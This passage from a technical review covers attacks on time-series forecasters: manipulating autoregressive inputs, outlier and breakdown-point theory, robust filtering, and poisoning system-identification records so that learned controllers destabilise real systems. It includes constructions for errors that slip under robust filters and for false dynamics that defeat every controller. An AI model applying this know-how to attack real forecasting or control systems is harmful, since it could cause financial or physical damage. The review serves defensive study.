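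An achievable target is a sequence of forecasts that the model could produce from some history. The attacker controls *d* inputs, so they can choose at most *d* of the *h* forecasts, and the model's weights determine the rest. With two days of history and three forecasts, the achievable targets form a plane in three-dimensional space, so almost all sequences of three forecasts are unachievable. With an order-five model and a ten-day horizon, the attacker can choose at most five of the forecasts, and the other five follow from them.

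If the attacker cannot reach the target, they can aim for the nearest achievable forecast. For a target of (1, 10, 10), with all days weighted equally, the nearest is about (−1.1, 11.7, 6.5). Alfeld and colleagues call the remaining distance the attacker's "disappointment".

Even an achievable target can require implausible inputs. To make the model forecast 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, the attacker would have to change Monday from 1 to about −14.9 and Tuesday from 2 to about −15.8. In a stationary model, targets further ahead are even harder to reach because the effect of any input has mostly faded by then. The model's dynamics therefore give some protection against an attacker who needs a specific false forecast, but little against one who only wants the forecast to be wrong.

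### Tests on random models and gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues compared their optimal attack with two simpler ones. The random attack tried 100 sets of changes and kept the best. The greedy attack chose the best change to the most recent value, held it fixed, then chose the best change to the value before it, and so on back through the history. It began with the most recent value because that value directly enters the most forecasts.

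The synthetic tests used stationary models of order five with random weights, a seven-step horizon, and a limit of one third on each change, up or down. On four models with 1,000 random targets each, neither the greedy nor the random attack was consistently better than the other, and the optimal attack's advantage varied by model. A broader test used 1,000 models with one target each. Greedy did slightly better than random on average, and both did much worse than the optimal attack. The optimal attack can't do worse than the others, but the size of the gap shows that an attacker who knows the weights gains a good deal from doing the full calculation.

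To test on real data, they fitted an order-five model to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike by 0.15 above the average price on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted equal dips. Both cared less about the other days. The printed weights emphasise the first and tenth days, which doesn't match the target and looks like a numbering error. Each attacker had a total budget of 0.1 and could only raise past values.

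The attacker seeking spikes came very close to the best achievable forecast. The attacker seeking dips largely succeeded on the tenth day but fell short on the fifth. The model's dynamics allowed the dip on the fifth day, so the budget rules must have prevented it. An attacker who can only raise past prices can lower a forecast only through inputs that have a negative effect on it, as Tuesday's price has on Thursday's in the small example.

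They then varied the budget on the gas data, limiting each change separately and allowing changes in both directions. Across 1,000 targets, all three attacks became less effective as the limit tightened from 0.5 towards zero, and the differences between them narrowed. Under a loose limit, the greedy attack could make a large early change that later ones could not repair. Tightening the limit left less room for such mistakes and meant that 100 random guesses covered more of the available options. A forecaster who limits how much people can alter the inputs therefore weakens the attack and reduces the benefit of planning it carefully.

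These experiments confirm that the calculation works on real prices. But they cover only one commodity and one starting date, and they measure how much the forecast changes rather than any trading profit from it.

### The worst case, and which reading to check

A forecaster usually doesn't know what an attacker wants, so Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, calculated the largest shift that any attacker could cause with changes of a given size. For a linear model, this shift is the size of the changes multiplied by the largest singular value of the matrix *M*.

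In the two-day example, the factor is about 0.92. The attacker reaches it by raising Monday by 0.64 and lowering Tuesday by 0.77, or the reverse. A change of the same overall size would give 0.77 if made to Tuesday alone and 0.70 if made to Monday alone.

The forecaster in the 2017 paper can verify one day's value independently, so that the attacker cannot falsify it. In the example, checking Tuesday is better than checking Monday, even though Monday has the larger weight, because Tuesday has more influence over the three forecasts together. Checking Tuesday cuts the worst-case squared error from 0.85 to 0.49, while checking Monday cuts it to 0.60.

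Alfeld and colleagues tested models of order five with a seven-day horizon on ten futures markets. They found that checking the best day reduced the worst-case loss by 78% to 97%. The loss is a squared error, so the error itself fell by roughly 53% to 83%. In every market, the best day to check was the most recent, which also had the largest weight.

That pattern did not hold in general. Among 10,000 random stationary models, the most recent day was the best choice in about 49%, the day with the largest weight was best in about 55%, and neither was best in about 24%. The forecaster needs the whole matrix *M* to choose well. The rule of thumb that worked for prices may fail on a series with a different pattern.

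Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, applied the same mathematics to Spacetime, a neural forecaster that condenses past readings into an internal state and then feeds its own predictions back in. If the nonlinear layers are replaced by ones that pass their input through unchanged, the worst-case error is again the largest singular value of a matrix. If the feedback loop is unstable, the bound on that error grows exponentially with the horizon, which corresponds to the φ = 1.1 row in the first table. If the part that reads the history is unstable, the bound also grows with the length of the history. In a simplified linear version trained on a noisy sine wave, the error rose with both the horizon and the history length.

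### Curved models and unseen data

A nonlinear model has no single φ, because its sensitivity to an input depends on the current values. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control*, a 2026 study of cement manufacturing, gives the usual approximation, which multiplies the model's local sensitivities at each step. If those are 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2, a small false change of 1 becomes 0.54 after three steps. With different current values, the same change might grow. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes this kind of propagation in AI weather models, where altered observations of two successive states of the atmosphere affect later forecast steps. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, so *M* is still needed for an exact account of a large attack.

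The 2016 attack also requires the attacker to see the whole history first, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues observe that most robustness studies of forecasting make a similar assumption. The attacker needs the history to hit a chosen target, because the gap *t* − *f* depends on all the readings. But pushing a linear forecast as far as possible from its original value requires only *M*, so an attacker who knows the weights can prepare those changes in advance.

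Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, drop the assumption. Their attacker changes the real quantity step by step, and each change also alters later true values, so planning ahead becomes important. In one simulation, the attacker wanted to halve the swings in the forecasts of an oscillating series. The attacker's average cost, which penalizes both missed targets and the changes themselves, was 133.9 with no attack and 11.5 with a planned one. It was 1,492 for a greedy attacker who considered only the next forecast, because each change disturbed the series and required a larger one afterwards.

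Planning had a much smaller advantage over the greedy attack on a model of US economic growth. The objective value, which the attacker tries to minimize, was 3.03 with planning, 3.23 with the greedy attack and 6.87 with no attack (all in ten-thousandths). Chen and Zhu also tested an attacker who had to estimate both the environment and the forecaster from observation. That attacker's objective value was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for one who knew both, but the forecasts did reach the target after a period of erratic changes. Full knowledge and a complete history therefore help the attacker, but neither is essential when the forecaster is linear or roughly linear.

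### Direct forecasts

A direct forecaster uses only measured values, so an error in Wednesday's forecast cannot affect Thursday's. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) call this strategy "immune to the accumulation of errors" in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*. Recursive forecasting is most vulnerable to this accumulation once the horizon exceeds the model's order, because all its inputs are then forecasts, as they are for Friday in the example.

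*LeapTS* (2026) puts bounds on the two kinds of error. If the model errs by at most ε(1) in a single step, and each step can stretch an existing error by a factor λ greater than 1, the recursive error after *P* steps is at most

$$\varepsilon(1)\,\frac{\lambda^P - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

With λ = 1.1 and ten steps, that bound is about 16 times the one-step error. The bound for a direct forecast has no accumulation term. It is ε(*P*), the error of forecasting *P* steps ahead in a single prediction, though the more distant value may be harder to predict.

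Errors can build up even without stretching. Some forecasting models predict the change at each step and add the changes together. This is like setting φ = 1, because an error doesn't shrink once it is in the total. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) tested this on sixteen datasets. By step 336, the error was 14 times its first-step size, compared with 5 times for models that predicted the level directly. The paper proposes shrinking the running total slightly at each step, which works like a φ below 1 and stops the errors from growing without limit.

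These results concern the model's own mistakes. A false reading is different because a direct forecaster takes it in as a measured value. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, show that applying a linear model with weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ twice gives a two-step model with weights *b*₁² + *b*₂ and *b*₁*b*₂. Weights of 0.5 and −0.6 give −0.35 and −0.3, the effects of Tuesday's and Monday's readings on Thursday's forecast. A direct linear model that had learned the same process correctly would have the same two weights, so it would react to the false reading in the same way.

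Switching to direct forecasts alone thus does not protect a linear forecaster from altered inputs. Nonlinear models can behave differently because applying a model repeatedly changes the set of functions it can represent. Green and colleagues found that this can make recursive forecasts either more or less accurate than direct ones, depending on the data. Alfeld and colleagues left attacks on direct and nonlinear forecasters to future work.

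### Comparison with a linear classifier

A linear image classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and picks a class based on whether the score is above or below zero. Raising one pixel by 1 changes the score by that pixel's weight. The calculation ends there, because the score does not become a pixel in the next image. Any change to an input with a nonzero weight changes a forecast, but a change to a pixel may leave the class the same. For example, if the score is 0.3 and the pixel's weight is 0.5, the attacker must lower the pixel by more than 0.6 to change the class.

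The recursion makes the forecaster look like a different kind of target, but Friday's forecast can also be written as a single weighted sum:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{Fri}} = 0.21 \times \text{Monday} - 0.475 \times \text{Tuesday}$$

An attacker who cares only about Friday's forecast has the same problem as one attacking a static linear model with those two weights. When several days matter, all their weights come from the same 0.5 and −0.6, and the attacker cannot change one day's forecast without changing others. This puts some combinations of forecasts out of reach, as would also happen in a static model with two inputs and three outputs. For a fixed linear model, time order determines the weights, but analyzing the attack does not require a new theory.

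This equivalence holds only while the model stays fixed. If the forecaster refits the model to a history that includes the false Tuesday value, the weights 0.5 and −0.6 change as well. Doubling the false change then no longer doubles its effect, and the result cannot be calculated from *M* alone.

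## Statistical theory of outliers in a training series

Refitting a model to a history that contains false values changes its weights, so the calculations for a fixed model no longer apply. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least the early 1970s. They call the false values outliers and usually attribute them to faulty instruments or freak events rather than attackers, but much of the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause.

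### Errors in the record and shocks to the process

Consider an AR(1) series with no constant:

$$z_t = \varphi z_{t-1} + a_t$$

Statisticians call the random term *a<sub>t</sub>* the innovation. It is the part of each value that the previous value does not determine. An additive outlier of size *h* at time τ changes the record *y<sub>t</sub>* but leaves the process alone:

$$y_\tau = z_\tau + h, \qquad y_t = z_t \ \text{ for } t \neq \tau$$

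An innovation outlier adds *h* to the shock *a*<sub>τ</sub>, and the process carries it forward:

$$y_t = z_t + \varphi^{\,t-\tau} h \ \text{ for } t \geq \tau$$

A factory meter that reports 90 instead of 60 produces an additive outlier, because the error does not affect later consumption. If a burst pipe half empties a reservoir, the result is an innovation outlier, because the next readings start from the lower level.

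To fit the model, an analyst examines the residuals, which here are each recorded value minus φ times the one before it. With φ = 0.8 and *h* = 5, the two kinds of outlier have opposite patterns:

| Change caused by the outlier | τ | τ + 1 | τ + 2 | τ + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: recorded values | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive: residuals | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation: recorded values | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
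| Innovation: residuals | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive outlier changes one observation and two residuals, while the innovation outlier changes many observations but only one residual. In an AR(*p*) model, an additive outlier can change *p* + 1 residuals. Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009) point out in *Robust Estimation for ARMA Models* that it can change every later residual in an autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model, which also uses past shocks to forecast. For example, if the forecast also subtracts half of the last shock, the residuals change by 5, −1.5, −0.75, −0.375 and so on.

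The table also shows how to build an additive outlier from innovation outliers. A shock of +5 at τ would add 4 to the next value, but a second shock of −4 cancels that. The record then contains a single wrong value, as if someone had misread the meter once. In general, one additive outlier of size *h* in an AR(1) series equals a pair of innovation outliers, *h* at τ and −φ*h* one step later. Agostinelli (2024), in *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"*, uses this example to show that an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which kind occurred. The analyst can only prefer the simpler explanation.

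The distinction matters because the two kinds have very different effects on least squares, which estimates φ as

$$\hat\varphi = \frac{\sum y_t\, y_{t-1}}{\sum y_{t-1}^2}$$

An additive outlier of size *h* adds *h*² to the denominator but only *h* times the sum of its two neighbours to the numerator, so a large one drives the estimate towards zero. In a series of 1,000 readings with φ = 0.8 and unit noise, a single false reading of about 100 reduces the estimate to roughly 0.17. After a large innovation outlier, the next value is about φ times the large one, so the pair lies on the correct line and pulls the estimate towards the truth. According to *Efficient and Consistent Robust Time Series Analysis* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2016), time-series statisticians conventionally regard innovation outliers as "good" and additive ones as the harder problem. Disturbing the real process once,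 at an arbitrary moment, therefore does little to mislead a model about its dynamics, and an attacker would be much more effective falsifying the log.

### Counting the affected rows

An AR(*r*) regression has one row for each value to predict, containing that value and the *r* values before it. A false value appears once as the target and once at each of the *r* lags, so it enters *r* + 1 rows.

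The same count applies to neural forecasters. Like the factory's noon reading, a false value moves through the training windows from last target to oldest input, so with *L* steps of history and a horizon of *H* it enters *L* + *H* of them. Each additional consecutive false value adds one more window, so *k* of them affect

$$L + H + k - 1$$

windows, except near the ends of the series. One false value affects 192 windows when *L* = *H* = 96, compared with the factory's 24 when *L* = *H* = 12. Setting *L* = *r*, *H* = 1 and *k* = 1 gives the *r* + 1 rows of the autoregression.

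The spacing of false values greatly changes how many windows they affect. With *L* = *H* = 12, a hundred false values spaced at least 24 steps apart affect 2,400 windows, each of which also contains 23 true values. A hundred false values in a row affect 123 windows, but 77 of those contain only false values.

If each value is false with probability ε, independently of the others, the share of windows containing at least one false value is 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*L*+*H*</sup>. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) gives the same formula for ordinary tables, with the number of columns as the exponent. The review concerns individual bad cells rather than entirely bad rows.

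| Share of false values | AR(3) rows affected | Windows affected, *L* = *H* = 12 | Windows affected, *L* = *H* = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 21% | 85% |
| 5% | 19% | 71% | Over 99.9% |

These percentages overstate the damage. Training usually averages the error over all *H* steps of each window. A false value is a target in *H* windows but only 1/*H* of the targets in each, so its total weight as a target equals that of one window, whether the horizon is 12 or 96. As an input, it matters only as far as the model relies on the lag where it appears, and fitting can reduce the weight of a lag that predicts badly.

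The copies can also work against each other. The false meter reading raised some predictions when it served as a target, but taught the model to discount high readings when it served as an input. Because the 192 overlapping windows all repeat one error, they are not separate pieces of evidence. Obioma and colleagues prove that, for models trained on squared error, a backdoor depends on the average difference between the false targets and the values that would naturally have followed the trigger. Variation around that average cancels out over many events.

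### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted data that can make its answer useless. The mean has a breakdown point close to zero, because one large enough value can move it anywhere. The median of independent data withstands corruption of almost half the values. Robust regression can also have a breakdown point of about 50% of rows, typically by giving little or no weight to rows that fit badly.

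In a time series, an attacker can corrupt half the rows used to fit a model by changing far fewer than half the values. If each false value spoils *r* + 1 rows, as it can in an AR(*r*) model, corrupting 1/(2*r* + 2) of the values is enough, which is 12.5% for AR(3). *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) gives this as an upper limit on the share of false values that affine equivariant regression methods can withstand. These are methods whose answers adjust consistently when the inputs are rescaled or mixed. Analysts often replace a series with the differences between its values, for example to remove a seasonal pattern. Each false value then enters two differences, which halves the limit.

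Generalised M-estimators, or GM-estimators, reduce the weight of both large residuals and unusual inputs. *Robust estimation of stationary continuous-time ARMA models via indirect inference* (Fasen-Hartmann and Kimmig, 2018) reports that their breakdown point for an AR(*r*) model is 1/(*r* + 1), or 25% for an AR(3), and cites an unpublished 1977 paper for the proof. At that share, evenly spaced false values contaminate every row. The figure is twice the limit of 1/(2*r* + 2) because it applies to a different class of estimators and uses a different definition of failure, under which an estimator breaks down once further contamination cannot make it worse.

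A similar count applies to autocovariance, the covariance between values a fixed number of steps apart, which many methods use to fit time-series models. Each false value spoils two pairs, one with an earlier value and one with a later one, so a quarter of the values can spoil half the pairs. *Robust estimation in time series with long and short memory properties* (Reisen and Fajardo, 2011) therefore gives 25% as the highest possible breakdown point for an autocovariance estimator. The paper's estimator relies on a robust measure of spread that has a breakdown point of 50% for a single set of values.

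The usual test for breakdown is whether corruption can push an estimate to infinity or to the edge of its range, but this test can miss breakdown when data depend on each other. In an AR(1) series, a huge false value pushes the least-squares estimate to zero, which looks reasonable because it is in the middle of the range from −1 to 1. Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, therefore ask whether the estimate still carries information about the clean series.

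Under that definition, they compared three estimators on AR(1) series with errors of random sign at random times. Least squares had a breakdown point of zero. Least median of squares, which minimises the median squared residual, had a breakdown point of 22.1%. Deepest regression, which here takes the median of the ratios between successive values, reached 50%. The last two both reach 50% in simple regression on independent data, so an estimator's robustness on independent data does not predict its robustness on a series.

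| Setting | Breakdown point |
|---|---|
| Best robust estimators, independent data | About 50% |
| Autocovariance estimators | At most 25% |
| GM-estimators, AR(*r*) | 1/(*r* + 1) |
| Affine equivariant regression, AR(*r*) | At most 1/(2*r* + 2) |
| Least median of squares, AR(1), random-sign errors | 22.1% |
| Deepest regression, AR(1), random-sign errors | 50% |

Similarly low limits apply to regression on ordinary tables. Hubert and colleagues prove that regression methods with two common equivariance properties cannot withstand more than a fraction of about 1/(*p* + 1) bad cells per column in any table with *p* inputs, because one bad cell in every row is enough to defeat them. Methods without these properties can withstand more, up to nearly 50% for cellwise least trimmed squares. A time series differs in that windowing copies each number an attacker changes into *r* + 1 rows.

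### One false value in seven

Raymaekers and Rousseeuw illustrated the problem with 1,000 simulated values from an AR(3) model with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 and a noise standard deviation of 1. They replaced every seventh value with 10. About 14% of the values were then false, but 569 of the 997 regression rows, or four in seven, contained at least one of them. Least squares gave weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.08. Least trimmed squares, which uses only the best-fitting subset of rows, also failed, because most rows contained a false value.

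Two methods that look for individual bad cells, 2SGS and cellMCD, came close to the true weights. 2SGS first filters out suspicious cells and treats them as missing, then applies a robust estimator to the rest. The cellMCD method identifies bad cells and fits the model at the same time.

Agostinelli repeated the simulation with a false value of 4 instead of 10. The smaller error is harder to find because the clean series has a standard deviation of about 1.9, which puts 10 more than five standard deviations from the mean but 4 only just over two. The default filter in 2SGS flagged none of the false values, and the estimates worsened.

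| Method | False value | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Least squares | 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 3.79 |
| Least trimmed squares | 10 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 2SGS | 10 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| cellMCD | 10 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| 2SGS | 4 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.84 |
| cellMCD | 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
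| Gervini–Yohai filter, then robust fit | 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.18 |
| Halfspace filter, then robust fit | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Halfspace filter, then deletion of flagged rows | 4 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

The repair was to filter the series once, before cutting it into rows. A univariate halfspace filter, which flags values far out in the overall distribution, caught all 143 false values and wrongly flagged 57 of the 857 clean ones. With the flagged values marked as missing, the robust fit came close to the true weights. The Gervini–Yohai filter, which works on a similar principle, helped less. The paper's text gives its detection rate as 32%, but the accompanying counts, 98 out of 143, correspond to 69%.

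Deleting every row that contained a flagged value worked almost as well, though it left fewer than 428 of the 997 rows. Deletion would not work for a forecaster with 12 steps of history and a horizon of 12, because every window would contain three or four false values and nothing would be left to train on.

The simulation is a favourable test for the halfspace filter. All the false values are equal, and Agostinelli reports the result for one setting of the filter on one simulated series. A false value of 2 would lie well inside the normal range, and a filter strict enough to flag it would also discard much of the clean data.

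### How far the coefficient moves

A breakdown point marks total failure, but an attacker may need to do much less damage than that. For an AR(1) series, partial damage can be calculated exactly, at least when the series is long.

With φ = 0.8 and unit noise, the variance of the clean series is 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.78, and the covariance between neighbouring values is 0.8 × 2.78 ≈ 2.22. Least squares estimates φ as the ratio of the second number to the first. Suppose that 5% of readings, at random times, carry an error of +5 or −5 with equal probability. The errors add 0.05 × 5² = 1.25 to the variance. They add nothing to the covariance, because each error is unrelated to its neighbours. The estimate therefore tends to

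$$\frac{2.22}{2.78 + 1.25} \approx 0.55$$

Genton and Lucas give the general formula, in which *p* is the share of false readings:

$$\hat\varphi \to \frac{\varphi}{1 + p\,(1-\varphi^2)\,h^2}$$

The refitted model underestimates how long departures from the mean persist. It predicts that 5% of today's departure will remain after five steps, when the correct figure is 33%. On clean data, its squared one-step error is about 17% higher than the true model's. However, a false live reading affects its next forecast less, shifting it by 0.55 times the error in the reading instead of 0.8 times.

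An ordinary regression on independent rows gives the same 0.55 if 5% of its inputs carry such errors and its targets are clean. In the series, each error also appears in a target, which raises the share of affected rows from 5% to 9.75%. But errors of random sign in the targets average out, so in a long series the extra affected rows add no bias.

Consecutive errors change the result because an error in an input then tends to come with an error in its target. If *c* is the correlation between neighbouring errors and γ is the variance of the clean series, the estimate tends to

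$$\hat\varphi \to \frac{\gamma\,\varphi + p h^2\, c}{\gamma + p h^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the true coefficient and the errors' own correlation, *c*. In the example, *c* has a weight of about 31%. If the errors come in runs of *m* with the same sign, and each run's sign is random, *c* is (*m* − 1)/*m*.

| Pattern of errors (5% of readings, size 5) | *c* | Estimate of φ |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, random sign | 0 | 0.55 |
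| Pairs with the same sign | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Runs of 5 with the same sign | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Runs of 10 with the same sign | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Runs of 10 with alternating signs | −0.9 | 0.27 |

Someone who controls 5% of the readings can move the estimate in either direction by rearranging errors of the same size. The number of affected rows does not predict the outcome. Both patterns with runs of ten affect about 5.5% of rows, but one raises the estimate slightly and the other cuts it by two-thirds.

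Outliers can damage a model even when they leave its estimated coefficient unchanged. Runs of five outliers leave the estimate of φ at 0.8 but raise the estimated noise variance from 1 to 1.45, which makes forecast intervals about 20% too wide.

### Accidents, worst cases and chosen targets

Most of this theory assumes one of two kinds of contamination. The first is random error, which models a faulty sensor reasonably well but an attacker poorly, because an attacker can choose the pattern in the last row of the table. Hubert and colleagues make a similar point about a family of methods built on correlations between pairs of columns, which perform well when contamination is not adversarial but are likely to perform worse when it is.

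In the second, a limited number of values can be anything. This covers every attacker who makes that many changes, but it also allows readings of a billion, which a simple range check would catch. In the 2019 paper by Alfeld and colleagues, a company wanted a buyer to fit weights that forecast rising profits. It could make a small change to every figure in its accounts. By the usual count, its data would then be 100% corrupted, far past any breakdown point, even though no single figure would have to look odd.

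Statisticians also measure damage short of breakdown. The influence function gives the effect of a very small amount of contamination, and the maximum bias curve gives the largest error that a given share of false values can cause in an estimate. Muma and Zoubir (2016) use both in *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation* to assess estimators for ARMA models. These measures still concern the fitted parameters, but an attacker who wants a particular forecast on a particular day also has to consider the readings the model will receive that day, and may not care whether the parameters are otherwise right.

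### Filters and bounded propagation

An additive outlier does its harm by spreading to later residuals. One way to stop this is to use a robust filter, which forecasts each value in turn from the cleaned values before it. If the recorded value is close to the forecast, the filter keeps it. If not, the filter replaces it with a value nearer the forecast and uses the replacement in later forecasts.

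Suppose φ is 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the filter limits departures from the forecast to 2. The last cleaned value was 1, so the forecast is 0.8. The true value is 1.2, but the record contains 6.2. The filter replaces 6.2 with 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, which makes the next forecast 2.24. That forecast would be 4.96 without the filter and 0.96 with the true value, so the filter cuts the error from 4 to 1.28.

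Muler and colleagues note two weaknesses in estimators based on such filters. They are biased even with unlimited data, and they lack the theory needed to calculate confidence intervals. Their alternative builds the limit into the model. In a bounded innovation propagation (BIP) model, a shock has its full effect at the time it occurs, but only a capped version carries forward:

$$y_t = \mu + a_t + \lambda_1 s_{t-1} + \lambda_2 s_{t-2} + \dots$$

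Here μ is the mean, and *s<sub>t</sub>* is the capped version of the shock *a<sub>t</sub>*. The cap leaves small shocks unchanged and limits those that are large relative to the usual shock. The λs describe how an ordinary ARMA process carries shocks forward (in an AR(1), they are φ, φ<sup>2</sup> and so on). The estimator fits both this model and an ordinary ARMA model, then keeps the one with smaller errors by a robust measure. With enough clean data it selects the ordinary model, so the protection does not reduce accuracy. In shorter series, a looser cap uses clean data more efficiently but lets more of each outlier through.

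Muma and Zoubir developed a related estimator that is easier to compute. It fits autoregressive models of increasing order one step at a time, which avoids the difficult search for a good starting point. They used it to clean recordings of the intervals between heartbeats.

Fasen-Hartmann and Kimmig tested a robust GM-based estimator on a continuous-time process that becomes an AR(1) series with φ ≈ 0.82 when sampled once per time unit. They put outliers of size 5 into about 10% of 1,000 readings and averaged the results over 50 simulated series. The standard likelihood method gave a value equivalent to φ ≈ 0.09, while the robust estimator gave 0.82.

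Such methods protect best against isolated, obvious errors. Bhatia and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct weights if few enough values are false, and later work has extended this type of guarantee to control systems. Cellwise least trimmed squares also protects live inputs by replacing any suspicious cell in a new row before forecasting from that row.

An attacker who knows the filter can stay within its limits. With φ = 0.8, errors of 1, 1.8, 2.44 and so on, approaching 5, change each residual by only 1. A filter with a limit of 2 would leave most of these readings unchanged, because they look like a process that receives a small extra push at every step. The attacker shifts the level of the series by up to 5 but barely changes the estimate of φ, because the false record still follows the true dynamics. An attacker who can rewrite the whole history can also change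 the estimate, by replacing the record with a series generated with φ = 0.55. Every residual in that series looks ordinary, and no estimator can recover 0.8 from it.

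## Proofs about learning a dynamical system from corrupted records

An attacker who rewrites the entire record of a system's behavior can make a model learn false dynamics. In control engineering this can cause physical damage, because engineers use the learned model to decide how to control a physical system. Control theorists have proved how much harm a corrupted record can do and when an engineer can still learn the true dynamics from it.

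### Least squares on a single run

Most of the proofs concern the linear system that Russo studied, or a version of it without the input:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The state *x<sub>t</sub>* might be a room's temperature relative to its normal level, and the input *u<sub>t</sub>* might be a heater's setting. *A* is how much of the state carries over to the next step, *B* is the heater's effect, and *w<sub>t</sub>* is a random disturbance.

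Given one trajectory, least squares picks the *A* and *B* that best predict each recorded state from the previous state and input. The inputs must vary, since nobody can learn what a heater does from a record in which its setting never changes. With a single state variable and no input, this is the AR(1) regression of the previous section.

Suppose an attacker changes the recorded states by Δ*x<sub>t</sub>* and the recorded inputs by Δ*u<sub>t</sub>*. The true *A* and *B* would still explain the altered record if the disturbances had been

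$$\tilde w_t = w_t + \Delta x_{t+1} - A\,\Delta x_t - B\,\Delta u_t$$

Let ψ̃<sub>t</sub> be the recorded state and input at time *t*, stacked in one column. Russo's formula for the error in the estimates is then

$$\big(\hat A - A,\; \hat B - B\big) = \Big(\sum_t \tilde w_t \tilde\psi_t^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_t \tilde\psi_t \tilde\psi_t^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The first sum measures how strongly the altered disturbances correlate with the recorded states and inputs. With untampered noise, this sum averages out over a long record, but an attacker can choose changes that prevent this. The second sum measures how much the recorded data vary. Because the formula divides by it, an attacker can also magnify the error by making the data appear to vary less than they did.

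Russo gives an example with *A* = 0.7 and *B* = 0.5, in which the experimenter uses random inputs to excite the system. The attacker replaces the recorded inputs with fresh random numbers from the same distribution and leaves the states unchanged. The new inputs are independent of the states, so the estimate of *B* tends to zero as the record grows. In the formula, the altered disturbance contains −0.5 times the false input, which produces an error of exactly −0.5. The estimate of *A* still tends to 0.7.

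An engineer who trusted this result would conclude that the heater does nothing. But the attack also works on data without time order, because replacing one column of any regression table with unrelated numbers drives that column's coefficient to zero.

Some engineers keep the set of all models that could have produced the data, instead of a single best estimate. Russo shows that the true model stays in this set only if the disturbances it needs to explain the altered data are ones the engineer considers possible. If real disturbances never exceed 1 in size and the attacker raises one recorded state by 3, the true model needs a disturbance of at least 2 to explain the record, so an engineer who assumes the limit of 1 rules it out. A controller designed to work for every remaining model may then fail on the real system.

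### What the residuals can reveal

Tests on the distribution of the inputs cannot detect the heater attack, because the false inputs have the right distribution. Russo proposes an F-test, which checks whether including the input reduces the squared residuals by more than chance would. Values above roughly 4 to 5 indicate a real effect. For records of 15, 100 and 1,000 steps, the test statistic was about 7, 29 and 233 on clean data, but below 1 on poisoned data. A low value does not prove tampering, since some inputs really have no effect, but it should make an engineer suspicious if they have seen the heater warm the room.

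A second clue is the size of the residuals. In the heater example their variance rises from 1 to 1.25, because the effect of the true input now looks like noise. Russo proves that changes unrelated to the noise cannot reduce the expected sum of squared residuals, so an engineer who knows the normal noise level can test whether the residuals are too large. The proof does not cover an attacker who reads the data first, because changes based on the recorded states also depend on the noise in them. Russo's simulations suggest that the test often works in that case too.

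A third clue is correlation between neighbouring residuals, which a test can look for because each false state disturbs two of them. Suppose *A* is 0.7, the noise has variance 1, there is no input, and every recorded state carries an independent error of variance 1. Neighbouring residuals, measured against the true system, then have a correlation of about −0.28.

But the engineer does not know the true system and has only the fitted model's residuals. Least squares lowers its estimate of *A* to about 0.46, which removes most of the pattern and leaves a correlation of only about −0.06. The residual variance is still 2.3 instead of 1, so in this example an engineer who knows the noise level would detect the tampering far more easily from the size of the residuals than from their correlation.

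In simulations, the attack that Russo designed to evade such tests still changed the estimates substantially.

### A false model that defeats every controller

Digge and colleagues prove a much stronger result about what an attacker can achieve. The engineer wants a feedback controller, which sets the input in proportion to the current state, *u<sub>t</sub>* = *Kx<sub>t</sub>*. With the controller running and no noise, the system follows

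$$x_{t+1} = (A + BK)\,x_t$$

The system is stable, meaning it settles down, if all the eigenvalues of *A* + *BK* are smaller than 1 in magnitude. These eigenvalues are the factors by which the system multiplies the state along certain directions at each step. If any is larger than 1 in magnitude, some disturbances grow without limit.

The attacker makes the data look as if they came from a system with *A* + δ*I* in place of *A*, where *I* is the identity matrix and δ is a number. The engineer then picks a *K* that stabilises the false system. According to the theorem, if |δ| is at least 2, every such *K* makes the real system unstable.

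The argument takes three steps. Adding δ*I* to a matrix adds δ to each of its eigenvalues, so each eigenvalue λ of the real controlled system corresponds to an eigenvalue λ + δ of the false one. The engineer has ensured that |λ + δ| < 1. It follows that

$$|\lambda| = |(\lambda + \delta) - \delta| \;\ge\; |\delta| - |\lambda + \delta| \;>\; |\delta| - 1 \;\ge\; 1$$

Every eigenvalue of the real system is therefore outside the stable range, whatever method the engineer used to choose *K*.

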